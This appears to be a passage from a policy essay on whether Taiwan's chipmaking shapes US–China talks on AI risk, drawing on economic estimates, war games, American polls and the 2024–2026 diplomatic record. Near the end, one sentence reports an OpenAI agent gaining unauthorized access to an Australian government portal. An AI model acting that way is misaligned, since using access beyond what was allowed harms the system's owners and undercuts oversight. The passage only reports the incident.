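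AI chips account for only a small part of the chip loss, because they use few of the world's advanced wafers. Bloomberg's industry estimates show the largest effects on phones, with Apple potentially losing more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen could together produce up to 1.9 million fewer vehicles in 2026, but only about 1 million fewer in 2030, because chip production is growing in the United States and Europe. Reshoring should reduce the losses from missing chips, but it will do little to reduce those from closed shipping lanes.

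China would have a large stake in peace even if Taiwan made no chips. CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* estimates that $1.4 trillion of Chinese imports and exports passed through the strait in 2022, including nearly a third of everything China imported.

### Who would lose most

Taiwan would lose by far the most, about 40 percent of its GDP. Bloomberg Economics took that number from other modern wars instead of calculating it. South Korea would lose 23 percent and Japan 14.7 percent. The European Union, which has no seat in the US–China talks, would lose 10.9 percent, almost the same as China.

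China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States, but the American economy is bigger. Based on 2024 GDP of about $19 trillion for China and $29 trillion for the United States, a war would cost each country roughly $2 trillion. A blockade would cost China about $1.7 trillion and the United States about $0.9 trillion. A long and complete blockade would not be a cheap alternative to invasion, because it would cost China about 80 percent as much as a war.

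Investors also expect a crisis to hurt China more than the West. CSIS's *Scared Strait* describes a series of exercises in which hedge funds, banks and multinational companies worked through possible crises. The participants expected to sell Chinese assets within hours of a serious incident, before anyone knew whether it would escalate. If the crisis then ended peacefully, they thought China and Taiwan would suffer more lasting damage than Western markets, because investors would fear a repeat. These are people's guesses about their own behavior, but such guesses are more useful here than usual because investors' expectations of each other are a large part of what moves markets.

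American AI companies depend more on TSMC than Chinese ones do, so the United States could lose a larger share of its AI capacity than China even if it lost a smaller share of its GDP.

Both governments still have a large economic interest in peace, which supports a weaker version of the shared-interest claim. But Taiwan's factories give them a reason to hold AI risk talks only if the talks make war less likely. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, which introduces a set of studies of what China would lose in a failed attack, cautions that the expected losses may not prevent a war.

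### The Hormuz comparison

The war with Iran in 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off supplies of oil, gas, fertilizer and industrial chemicals. By April, the International Monetary Fund was warning of a possible global recession. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that losing access to Taiwan would be much worse, citing Bloomberg's estimates of about 5 percent of world GDP for a blockade and nearly 10 percent for a war. Companies cannot easily stockpile chips or replace them with others, because a new chip may require them to redesign their software and get the product certified again.

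This compares a forecast for Taiwan with a real disruption whose full cost nobody knew in April. Oil and chip shortages also do different kinds of damage. A car without fuel stops at once, whereas phones and servers keep working when the supply of new chips ends. A chip cut-off might therefore reduce GDP more than an oil shock of the same length while causing less immediate hardship.

Investors do not seem very worried about a blockade or a war. In June, Dobell (2026) noted in *What a Taiwan war would mean* that Taiwan's stock market had just passed India's to become the world's fifth largest, driven by enthusiasm for AI. Investors may think a war is unlikely, or they may see no good way to protect themselves against one.

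### CSIS's invasion games

In a war game, people play the governments or armed forces in a conflict, and rules or computer models determine the result of each move. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) describes a game that the think tank CSIS ran 24 times, in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. The players included retired officers, think tank experts and government officials, according to *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (Military Times).

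In most runs of the war game, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the Chinese invasion. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) reports that the other outcomes included a long stalemate and a Chinese victory. Even when they won, the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. Task & Purpose, a military news site, highlighted the game's warning of a "pyrrhic victory", in which the United States wins but suffers more than China in the long run.

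The game measured territory and military losses but not chip production. It can help estimate the chance that an invasion succeeds, but it cannot show whether TSMC would lead either side to fight harder or stop sooner.

### CSIS's blockade games

CSIS's later games covered a blockade in 2028, and their rules did include chip production. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports on 26 runs. In 21 of them, CSIS staff played through 20 weeks with each side held to a set level of force, from coast guard boardings up to a wider war. In the other five, about 50 outside experts played as China, the United States, Taiwan and Japan. These teams could escalate, back down or negotiate, and they played three to five weeks of the crisis in a day. None of the players came from China. The rules excluded nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan would resist.

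Electricity was the main limit on chip production, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, whereas chipmaking materials are light enough to fly in. The rules gave chip factories priority for power, so the factories kept running while other industries shut down. When electricity fell to 40 percent of normal, the rules cut the power for chips and electronics by 44 percent. At 20 percent, nearly all production stopped.

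CSIS also calculated what would happen if no ships got through. Natural gas would run out in about 10 days, but chip production would continue until week 9, when Taiwan would run out of coal. With larger fuel stocks and rationing, production would fall by half in week 12 and mostly stop by week 18. The loss is much slower than in Bloomberg's blockade, where the world loses Taiwan's chips for the whole year. CSIS assumed that finished chips could still leave by air, while Bloomberg assumed that China would close the airspace too. The supply of AI chips would therefore depend heavily on whether China was willing to stop cargo planes.

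Outside help made a large difference. When China used only submarines and mines and the United States helped counter them near Taiwan, electricity was back to normal from week 7. In a run where China bombed the power grid, electricity fell to zero in week 5. CSIS repeated that run with a grid that suffered half the damage and took half as long to repair, and electricity averaged about 75 percent. Protecting power stations might therefore do more for the chip supply in a war than protecting chip factories.

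The five open-ended games developed very differently. Two turned into all-out conventional wars with strikes on mainland China and Guam. In the third, the US team refused to escort ships to Taiwan and instead seized Chinese cargo vessels at distant straits. The fourth ended during talks about a Chinese demand that Taiwan's president resign and American forces leave the island. In the fifth, China and Japan agreed to escort ships to Taiwan together.

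None of the moves that CSIS describes in these games was a response to the chip supply. Chip factories got priority for electricity because the designers had written it into the rules. In its recommendations, CSIS worries that other countries might press Taiwan to submit to get chip shipments resumed quickly. The world's need for chips would then work against Taiwan, whereas the silicon shield argument is that this need protects it.

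The games also cast doubt on Bloomberg's war scenario, which assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland. American missiles hit mainland China in two of the five open-ended games. Most teams did not want to escalate, but according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), they often made small escalations to send a signal, and the other side answered with its own. CSIS found that teams often misread such signals unless they also talked to each other. This supports keeping official channels open in a crisis, although military channels would matter most.

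Five games are too few to estimate how often a blockade would lead to war. CSIS also told the players to make the most effective moves they could rather than guess what the real governments would do. The results show some ways a crisis could develop, but they are weak evidence about what Xi Jinping or an American president would choose.

### Games about chip supply

Other games focus on chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) ran one online with American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. It began with a disruption that caused a worldwide shortage of leading-edge chips. The Chinese team mostly used economic tools, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. It offered incentives to foreign engineers, restricted Taiwanese farm exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. It used military force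 only to support these measures or distract from them.

Chips clearly affected what the players did in this game, but the designers had made chips its subject. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) criticizes the exercise on roughly these grounds, arguing that other issues matter more in the dispute. The game is better evidence of how China might try to gain influence over TSMC than of how much it wants to.

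RAND held a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of an imagined crisis, with officials from the US government and Congress and people from industries that rely on chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* reports that participants found there were generally no good short-term responses to the chip shortage that would follow a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. The researchers finished their work in August 2022, before TSMC was making chips in Arizona, and did not consider the results definitive. Still, officials who expect to have no good options in a crisis have more reason to seek agreements beforehand.

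A 2024 exercise in Taiwan also covered the chip industry. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, participants worried about foreign customers building alternatives to Taiwan's factories and about pressure to cut carbon emissions, as well as armed conflict.

No team in any of these games had to decide whether to go ahead with a meeting on AI risk while its forces faced the other side's around Taiwan. A game could easily test this by scheduling such a meeting for a week after a blockade began, with some runs in which Taiwan made no AI chips. If teams canceled the meeting just as often in those runs, dependence on Taiwan's chips would probably not be why they canceled.

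## What officials and publics say about fighting for chips

American and Taiwanese officials both connect chips to Taiwan's defense, but for different purposes. The Americans want more of the factories in the United States, while the Taiwanese want protection for the island, which still has most of them. Polls suggest that Americans accept chips as a reason to defend Taiwan when a pollster mentions them, but that few bring them up on their own. These statements and polls are a poor guide to what an American president or Xi Jinping would do in a crisis, because officials choose their words to persuade, and people who answer polls in peacetime are not deciding whether to go to war.

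### Lutnick's demand for half of the chips

US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview in September 2025 that it was vital for Taiwan to let the United States produce 50 percent. It is a little unclear what the 50 percent referred to. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) described the goal as US production of half the chips Americans need. CNN's John Liu, in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*, described an even split of Taiwan's own production, which would be a bigger move. North American customers bring in about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue, so making half of their chips in the United States would shift roughly a third of TSMC's production.

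Lutnick brought up the silicon shield himself and argued that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking makes the island harder for the United States to protect. If Taiwan makes 95 percent of the chips, he asked, "how am I gonna get it to protect you?" He seems to have meant that the United States needs chips to fight a war and could not get them by plane or ship from an island under attack. With half of production at home, he said, the country would have the capacity to do what it needed to do.

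The usual argument is that American dependence on Taiwan makes the United States more willing to defend the island. Lutnick argued that dependence makes it less able to. Both could be true, in which case moving production out of Taiwan would make the United States less willing but more able to defend it. Lutnick did not say what the United States would do with the extra capacity if China attacked.

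Many people in Taiwan took his remarks as a threat. Lawrence Chung reported in the South China Morning Post on worries that Washington would not guarantee the island's defense unless Taiwan moved a large share of its chip production. According to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025), Lutnick had suggested that Taiwan would get "some kind of security guarantee" in return. A real guarantee would go well beyond current US law, and a commerce secretary probably could not offer one.

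After returning from tariff talks in Washington, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her team had never committed to a 50–50 split and that Taiwan "will not agree" to one. Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, called the demand "outright plunder" and said that Taiwan would lose its strategic leverage if it gave up the most advanced production.

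Lutnick was still pressing the point a year later. In September 2026 he told CNBC that Taiwan had agreed to move 40 percent of its chip production to the United States, according to *Lutnick*, a story by Patrick Chen and Ai Chi for the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus. By then he was also promising tariffs on companies that do not make chips in the United States. TSMC's announced plants would not reach 40 percent for many years, because the company is building more of them in Taiwan than abroad.

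His remarks are best read as bargaining in a trade negotiation, and they are weak evidence about whether the United States would fight. But an American cabinet member publicly tied Taiwan's defense to a commercial demand, which makes it harder for Washington to tell Beijing that the island's security is not up for negotiation.

### Taipei's claim to be indispensable

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, made the opposite case in "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", published in Foreign Affairs in November 2026. He borrowed the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of the AI industry as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argued that the United States must be ahead of China in every layer to win the AI race, and that it needs Taiwan to do so, according to Voice of America (2026). He had made a similar argument in June in *Why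 Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026), warning that the whole system collapses if any layer is missing.

Lin was also answering President Trump, who has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. Lin said that Taiwan did not weaken that industry, and that its investment in manufacturing lowers American costs and lets Silicon Valley turn designs into products quickly.

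A State Department spokesperson gave Voice of America a friendly but cautious response, saying that the international community benefits from engagement with Taiwan and calling the island a vibrant democracy. The spokesperson also welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion for American factories, an investment that could eventually make Taiwan less indispensable.

Taiwanese officials do not always lead with chips. A year before the foreign minister's article, Lin Fei-fan, a senior official on Taiwan's National Security Council, also wrote in Foreign Affairs. He called the island's future a test of whether the international order can withstand "the pressure of authoritarian expansionism", the Taipei Times reported. Unlike the foreign minister's argument, his does not depend on Taiwan making AI chips. The foreign minister's argument has another weakness, which is that it presents Taiwan as the way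 to win a race, so a US–China agreement to slow the race would make Taiwan less valuable to Washington. Taipei therefore has some reason to be uneasy about the AI talks, in which it has no seat.

Some Taiwanese dislike the shield argument because of how it makes the island look. Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, wrote in the Taipei Times that it portrays Taiwan's partners as caring more about chips than about Taiwan's 23 million people, and the Taiwanese as holding the world hostage. He thinks Taiwan should appeal to voters in other democracies and leave whatever economic leverage it has to technocrats. He also asks what would happen if another technology replaced chips, and worries that the gap between well-paid chip workers and everyone else is feeding populism in Taiwan.

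At a semiconductor trade show in Taipei in September 2026, Taiwan's Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu said that Taiwan uses technology "to connect with the world, not to control it", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). President Lai said at the same show that the island's strength in chips rested on democracy and the rule of law. Tien Wu, the chief operating officer of the Taiwanese chip-packaging company ASE, was blunter about American pressure. He said that making things abroad was politically right and that "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

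Oeuillet objects to the messaging, and he could be right even if chips do deter Beijing, because a government can benefit from other countries' dependence without reminding them of it.

### Whether chips could justify a war

Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China's military, replied to this kind of appeal a week after Lin's article appeared. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention. China has nuclear weapons, would be fighting close to home and cares intensely about the outcome, while he considers the US interests at stake secondary for most Americans.

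Goldstein welcomes TSMC's factories in Arizona, which in theory should make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. But he worries that such a large investment could give Americans an economic interest in protecting the island, and might come to look like "a large bribe". Some Taiwanese writers expect the same effect and are pleased about it.

Goldstein's argument is about what the United States should do, and he makes it because he fears the country might do otherwise. His argument therefore doesn't count against the claim that dependence makes American intervention more likely.

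Other Americans draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. An article in The Wall Street Journal (May 2026) calls Taiwan the "factory floor" for American leadership in AI and argues that a country trying to win the AI race cannot let its chief rival control that floor. This is a reason to keep China out of Taiwan, but it does not establish how much risk of nuclear war would be acceptable. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that Washington use AI's dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for the island's stability to both Americans and Beijing. That case would be harder to make to Beijing, because Chinese companies have largely lost access to TSMC's best AI chips.

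Specialists who support Taiwan often give several reasons at once. In testimony to the Senate in November 2025, Bonnie Glaser (2025) described Taiwan's democracy as an alternative to the Chinese political system and then discussed its chips. Combining reasons this way makes it hard to know whether people would change their minds if one reason no longer applied.

### Chinese statements about TSMC

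Beijing's public comments on TSMC's move to America have mostly attacked the Taiwanese government. In early 2025 the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles China's relations with the island, accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving away the chip industry to win American support for independence. The KMT made a similar complaint about Lutnick's demand, and the office was probably hoping to reach the same Taiwanese voters. The comment suggests that Beijing would like the factories to stay in Taiwan, but it does not show that Beijing would avoid a war to keep them running.

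The most quoted Chinese remark about TSMC came from the economist Chen Wenling. In May 2022 she told a forum at Renmin University in Beijing that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and, in particular, seize TSMC. She also complained that the company was speeding up its move to the United States.

Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank with close ties to the government's economic planning agency. She was not a government official and had no role in military decisions. Chinese media carried the speech, so the authorities evidently tolerated the idea, but the government did not adopt it as policy.

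Her remark was also conditional on severe sanctions. It fits Copeland's theory about expected cut-offs better than it fits the argument for a preventive attack, because Chen wanted China to have TSMC's production, not just to deny it to the United States.

### How the wording of American polls changes the answer

Americans' support for fighting over Taiwan depends a lot on how pollsters ask. In a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, 43 percent would send US troops if China invaded and about half were opposed, according to Station HYPO's *Growing number of Americans back US Navy response if China blockades Taiwan* (2025). *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan* (2025), from the Reagan Institute, a think tank that favors a strong military, reports 60 percent support for committing US forces that same year, up from 48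 percent in 2024.

Two polls from May 2026 also differ. *Americans Dislike China, Waver on Whether To Help Taiwan* (Boyer, 2026) reports that fewer than 40 percent of respondents in an Economist/YouGov poll supported using military force to protect Taiwan. Napolitan News Service's *2 in 3 Say US Should Recognize Taiwan and Defend Them* (2026) found 47 percent support when respondents were asked about the United States intervening together with its allies.

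| Poll | Sample | What respondents were asked to support | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago Council, 2025 | US public | Sending US troops if China invades | 43% |
| Chicago Council, 2025 | US public | Using the US Navy to break a blockade | 47% |
| Reagan Institute, October 23 to November 3, 2025 | 2,507 adults | Committing US forces if China invades | 60% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 15 to 18, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | Using US military force to protect Taiwan | Under 40% |
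| Napolitan News Service, published May 20, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | The US and allies actively intervening if Taiwan is attacked | 47% |

"Troops" probably makes people think of soldiers fighting on the island, while "forces" could mean ships and aircraft. The Reagan Institute also presents its options as ways of "coming to Taiwan's defense", which may encourage people to agree. Support rose between 2024 and 2025 in both organizations' polls, and this rise is more informative than the level of support in either poll. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) also reports that Americans prefer to keep the status quo between Taiwan and China.

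Opinion can also change quickly once fighting starts. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), which interviewed 1,254 adults in late May and early June, 54 percent approved of that year's military action against Iran and 45 percent disapproved. Approval had fallen by November, according to the institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026). Support for a war over Taiwan could also fall, even if it started at 60 percent.

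### How much chips matter to Americans

Before asking about military options in its autumn 2025 *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes*, the Reagan Institute asked how important it was for the US military to defend Taiwan. Seventy-seven percent of respondents called it important. The pollsters then asked those people why, without suggesting any answers. The most common reason, at 23 percent, was that Taiwan is an ally or strategic partner, followed by defending democracy and sovereignty at 16 percent. Fourteen percent gave an economic reason, a category that included supply chains and the global economy. That is about 11 percent of everyone in the survey, and some of them may not have been thinking of chips.

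Chips drew much more support as a reason to defend Taiwan when pollsters suggested them. In another Reagan Institute survey, released in June 2025, 71 percent of respondents said that Taiwan being one of the world's largest chip producers made them more likely to support a commitment to defend it, according to the Taipei Times. But two other reasons scored 70 percent each: that Taiwan's defense is critical for allies such as Japan, and that failing to defend Taiwan would signal to China that the United States does not stand by its allies, Taiwan News reported. Respondents found the chip argument reasonable, but they seem to find any respectable argument for defending Taiwan about equally reasonable.

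Napolitan News Service told respondents that Taiwan supplies 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips (the published summary calls them "superconductor" chips). After reading this, 65 percent said that the United States and its allies should intervene, up from 47 percent. Only 14 percent disagreed.

It is unclear how much of the 18-point increase came from the particular fact people read, because no comparison group read a different one, for example about Taiwan's elections. People may also have noticed that the pollster had just given them a reason to say yes, and some probably had no firm opinion to begin with. *Nonpartisans and Attitudes on Military Intervention* (2024) discusses the possibility that Americans without a party attachment oppose defending Taiwan because they are unsure of the benefits, and become more supportive as they learn more.

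A survey experiment deals with the comparison problem by randomly giving people different descriptions of a situation and comparing their answers. Since the groups are otherwise alike on average, a large difference in the answers probably comes from the descriptions. In *Chips and democracy*, Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025) ran two such experiments to test whether Americans' willingness to intervene for another country depends on whether it is a democracy and whether it makes advanced chips.

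Democracy increased support more consistently than chips did. Making advanced chips increased support significantly during a severe chip shortage, but the effect shrank after supplies stabilized. This is some evidence for a conditional version of the silicon shield. The two experiments took place at different times, so something other than the shortage may have changed the result. If the shortage was the cause, support for defending Taiwan might rise during a blockade as phones and cars became hard to buy.

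The experiments also bear on Goldstein's worry. Americans were more willing to defend a country that had built advanced chip plants in the United States. Lin and colleagues suggest that fairness and partnership may partly explain this, along with strategic interest. In the short run, TSMC's Arizona plants might strengthen American public support for Taiwan, even as they reduce the strategic need to defend it.

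AI companies' need for TSMC's chips grew a great deal between late 2025 and late 2026, but the share of Americans who called defending Taiwan important fell from 77 percent to about 70 percent in the Reagan Institute's surveys. Support for giving Taiwan military equipment also fell. Americans had become more pessimistic about allies in general, so this does not show that the argument for defending Taiwan because of its chips had lost its appeal, but other influences on opinion were evidently stronger.

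Judging by the polls, a president could bargain fairly freely with Beijing over technology. In its June 2026 survey, the Reagan Institute asked about a trade deal that would ease restrictions on advanced technology with possible military uses in return for Chinese rare earth minerals and purchases of American farm products. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 48 to 44 percent, which is close to a tie because only half the sample got the question. Yet in late 2025, 65 percent supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Many Americans apparently dislike such sales in principle but would accept some of them in return for large enough concessions.

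### Opinion in Taiwan and among specialists

Liu writes that TSMC's American investments have caused "fear and resignation" among Taiwanese people, but this is a reporter's description, not a poll result. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, by Kafura, Jin and colleagues, compares American and Taiwanese surveys from 2025. Majorities in both countries thought the US military was stronger than China's and saw China's rise as a critical threat, but Americans were more cautious about direct military involvement. In Taiwan, views of the relationship with Washington differ by party, according to Stanford FSI's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

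These results do not show whether Taiwanese people think TSMC protects them. Respondents might expect American help because of the island's location, its democracy or its chips, and a question about the United States does not separate these reasons. Pollsters could learn more by asking directly whether the factories make a Chinese attack less likely. They could also remind a random half of respondents about the Arizona plants to see whether this lowers their confidence.

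Surveys of specialists have a similar limitation, because their forecasts of American intervention combine every possible motive for it. In a survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts that CSIS published in January 2024, most in both groups expected the United States to intervene if China invaded, and the Americans were more confident. Researchers could isolate the role of chips by asking the same experts how likely intervention would be if American factories could already supply the AI industry.

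## What the diplomatic record of 2024 to 2026 shows

Disputes over Taiwan have not visibly stopped any official US–China talks on AI since those talks began in 2024. But Beijing halted nuclear arms-control talks that year over American weapons for Taiwan. For most of 2026, President Trump held back a large weapons package for Taiwan while he met Xi Jinping three times. The AI talks have therefore run in fairly calm conditions, so their survival is limited evidence that they would withstand a more serious dispute. Still, unlike polls and war games, this record shows what the two governments actually did.

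### AI talks and nuclear talks in 2024

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials first met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, to discuss its risks. The White House and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Export controls therefore came up at the first meeting. Neither government mentioned Taiwan in its short public account.

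The Chinese delegation came to the Geneva meeting even though Biden had signed a law three weeks earlier that included $2 billion to help Taiwan pay for American weapons. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists this money alongside the arms sales of the same period.

In July 2024, China halted separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control. Officials from the two countries had met in November 2023, and Washington had proposed another round. On July 17, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China would "hold off" on discussing one because of US arms sales to Taiwan. He added that talks could continue only if the United States respected China's "core interests". The State Department answered that halting the talks would undermine strategic stability and raise the risk of an arms race.

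The sales were small by later standards. Liang mentions two from that June, one of $300 million for fighter-jet parts and one of $360 million for drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

This episode is the clearest evidence from these three years that Beijing will use talks about a shared danger as leverage over Taiwan. But nuclear arms control does not depend on Taiwanese chips, so the episode points to Beijing's general practice of tying other talks to Taiwan. So does its response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022, when it suspended talks on climate change, narcotics and the return of illegal immigrants.

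Beijing may also have welcomed an excuse to avoid nuclear arms talks. The Pentagon estimates that China has over 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). A country still building up its arsenal has little to gain from talks that could freeze it at a lower level. If that was part of Beijing's reason, AI talks are most at risk when Washington wants them more than Beijing does.

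In late October 2024, the Biden administration approved the sale of about $2 billion of air-defense missiles and radars to Taiwan. Three weeks later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to agree to, since neither government was known to want anything else and they set no way to verify it. Even so, Beijing accepted a position on AI and nuclear weapons four months after refusing to discuss nuclear weapons, and shortly after an arms sale about three times as large as the two from June. The two governments did not hold a second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

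### The $11 billion and $14 billion arms packages

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan, the largest package ever. It was worth more than everything the United States had approved for the island during Biden's four years, according to *During Taiwan Visit, Rep. McCaul Says He's 'Confident'* (DeCamp, 2026). China responded with military drills that rehearsed a blockade.

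The package did not interrupt regular AI talks, because there were none at the time. Trump still went to Beijing five months later, so the record arms sale did not end contact between the leaders. One reason may be that Beijing still hoped to stop the weapons from arriving. Madhani and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the package had "yet to move forward".

That December, Trump also signaled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. There is no public sign that he meant the chips as compensation for the weapons, and they would have been poor compensation. By May, reportedly no H200s had reached China because the Chinese government was restricting purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

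A second package, worth about $14 billion, includes missiles, air-defense systems and anti-drone weapons. Lawmakers approved it in January 2026, but the sale cannot go ahead until Trump formally sends it to Congress. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported on November 19 that the package was still waiting at the White House.

Accounts differ on when the hold began. Wu (2026) writes in *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* that the United States paused the deal after the leaders' May meeting in Beijing. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan Fared during the 2026 Trump-Xi Summit* cites reports from early in the year that the administration was already holding the deal as a gesture to Beijing. If the earlier date is right, Trump made the concession before Xi could ask for it in person.

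### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Two days before he left, a reporter asked him whether the United States should still sell weapons to Taiwan, and he said he would "have that discussion with President Xi". Earlier administrations had avoided discussing arms sales with Beijing, in line with the Six Assurances.

In the Chinese account of the main meeting, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship and warned that handling it badly could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The White House account covered economic cooperation and Iran but did not mention Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House omission suggests Taiwan non-negotiable* (2026). Thomas Shattuck, of the University of Pennsylvania, took the omission to mean that Taiwan was not really up for negotiation. Patricia Kim, of the Brookings Institution, thought the two governments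 were just emphasizing what suited them.

Kim's explanation fits later events better. On May 15, Trump said he had heard Xi's concerns about the arms package and had not yet decided what to do about it. The next day he told Fox News that his decision "depends on China" and called the package a negotiating chip. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said during the same visit that US policy on Taiwan had not changed.

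On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that this confirmed earlier remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. CSIS noted that Beijing gave no date and that Washington had not issued a similar statement. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang said the summit achieved almost nothing on science and technology.

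The two governments agreed to talk about AI without first settling who may buy the chips it runs on. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls did not come up. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing, which felt less urgency about getting the controls eased as China became more self-sufficient.

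Beijing was more guarded about military contacts. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had discussed visiting China that summer. Within days of the summit, the Financial Times reported that Beijing would not approve the trip until Trump decided on the $14 billion package. Reuters could not verify the report, according to StratNews Global's *Taiwan Arms Package Becomes New U.S.-China Flashpoint*. If it is true, Beijing made the visit depend on Trump's arms decision the same week it publicly welcomed AI talks. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record, and it suggests that Beijing treats AI talks differently from military ones.

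### Washington, September 2026

Trump kept putting off his decision on the arms package over the summer. In early June he said "We're looking at that", according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reported that Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman visiting Taipei in August, expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon. McCaul also said that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales to Taiwan.

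On September 12, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that China had threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the United States approved any new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. Kyodo cited several unnamed people familiar with the relationship, and The Straits Times carried the story in *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Trump cared a lot about the visit because he wanted diplomatic successes to show voters before November's congressional elections.

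Washington approved no large new arms package, and the visit went ahead. The threat may have made no difference, since Trump had already been withholding the weapons for months. One of Kyodo's sources described Beijing as cooperative and said it was not obstructing dialogue with the United States.

On September 20, four days before Trump and Xi met, US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York. The discussion took place during economic and trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the channel before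 the two leaders met.

Both governments published the result after the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two nearly identical texts, which establish a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one keeps "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would take place in November. The word "next" suggests that both counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

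Washington and Beijing had agreed to have a phone line but apparently not on when to use it. Neither text defines what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear what one government would have to tell the other.

Fear of AI seems to explain the agreement better than chips do. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several AI companies called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive argued that this would require cooperation with China. At first, Trump dismissed such warnings as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese media called them fearmongering to help the United States. But when the leaders met, Xi said their governments could "together guard against the misuse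 or malicious use of AI".

The summit produced progress on several subjects, including AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Beijing was generally cooperative, so we can infer little from the launch of the AI dialogue about how well the dialogue would do if the rest of the relationship went badly.

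### Shenzhen, November 2026

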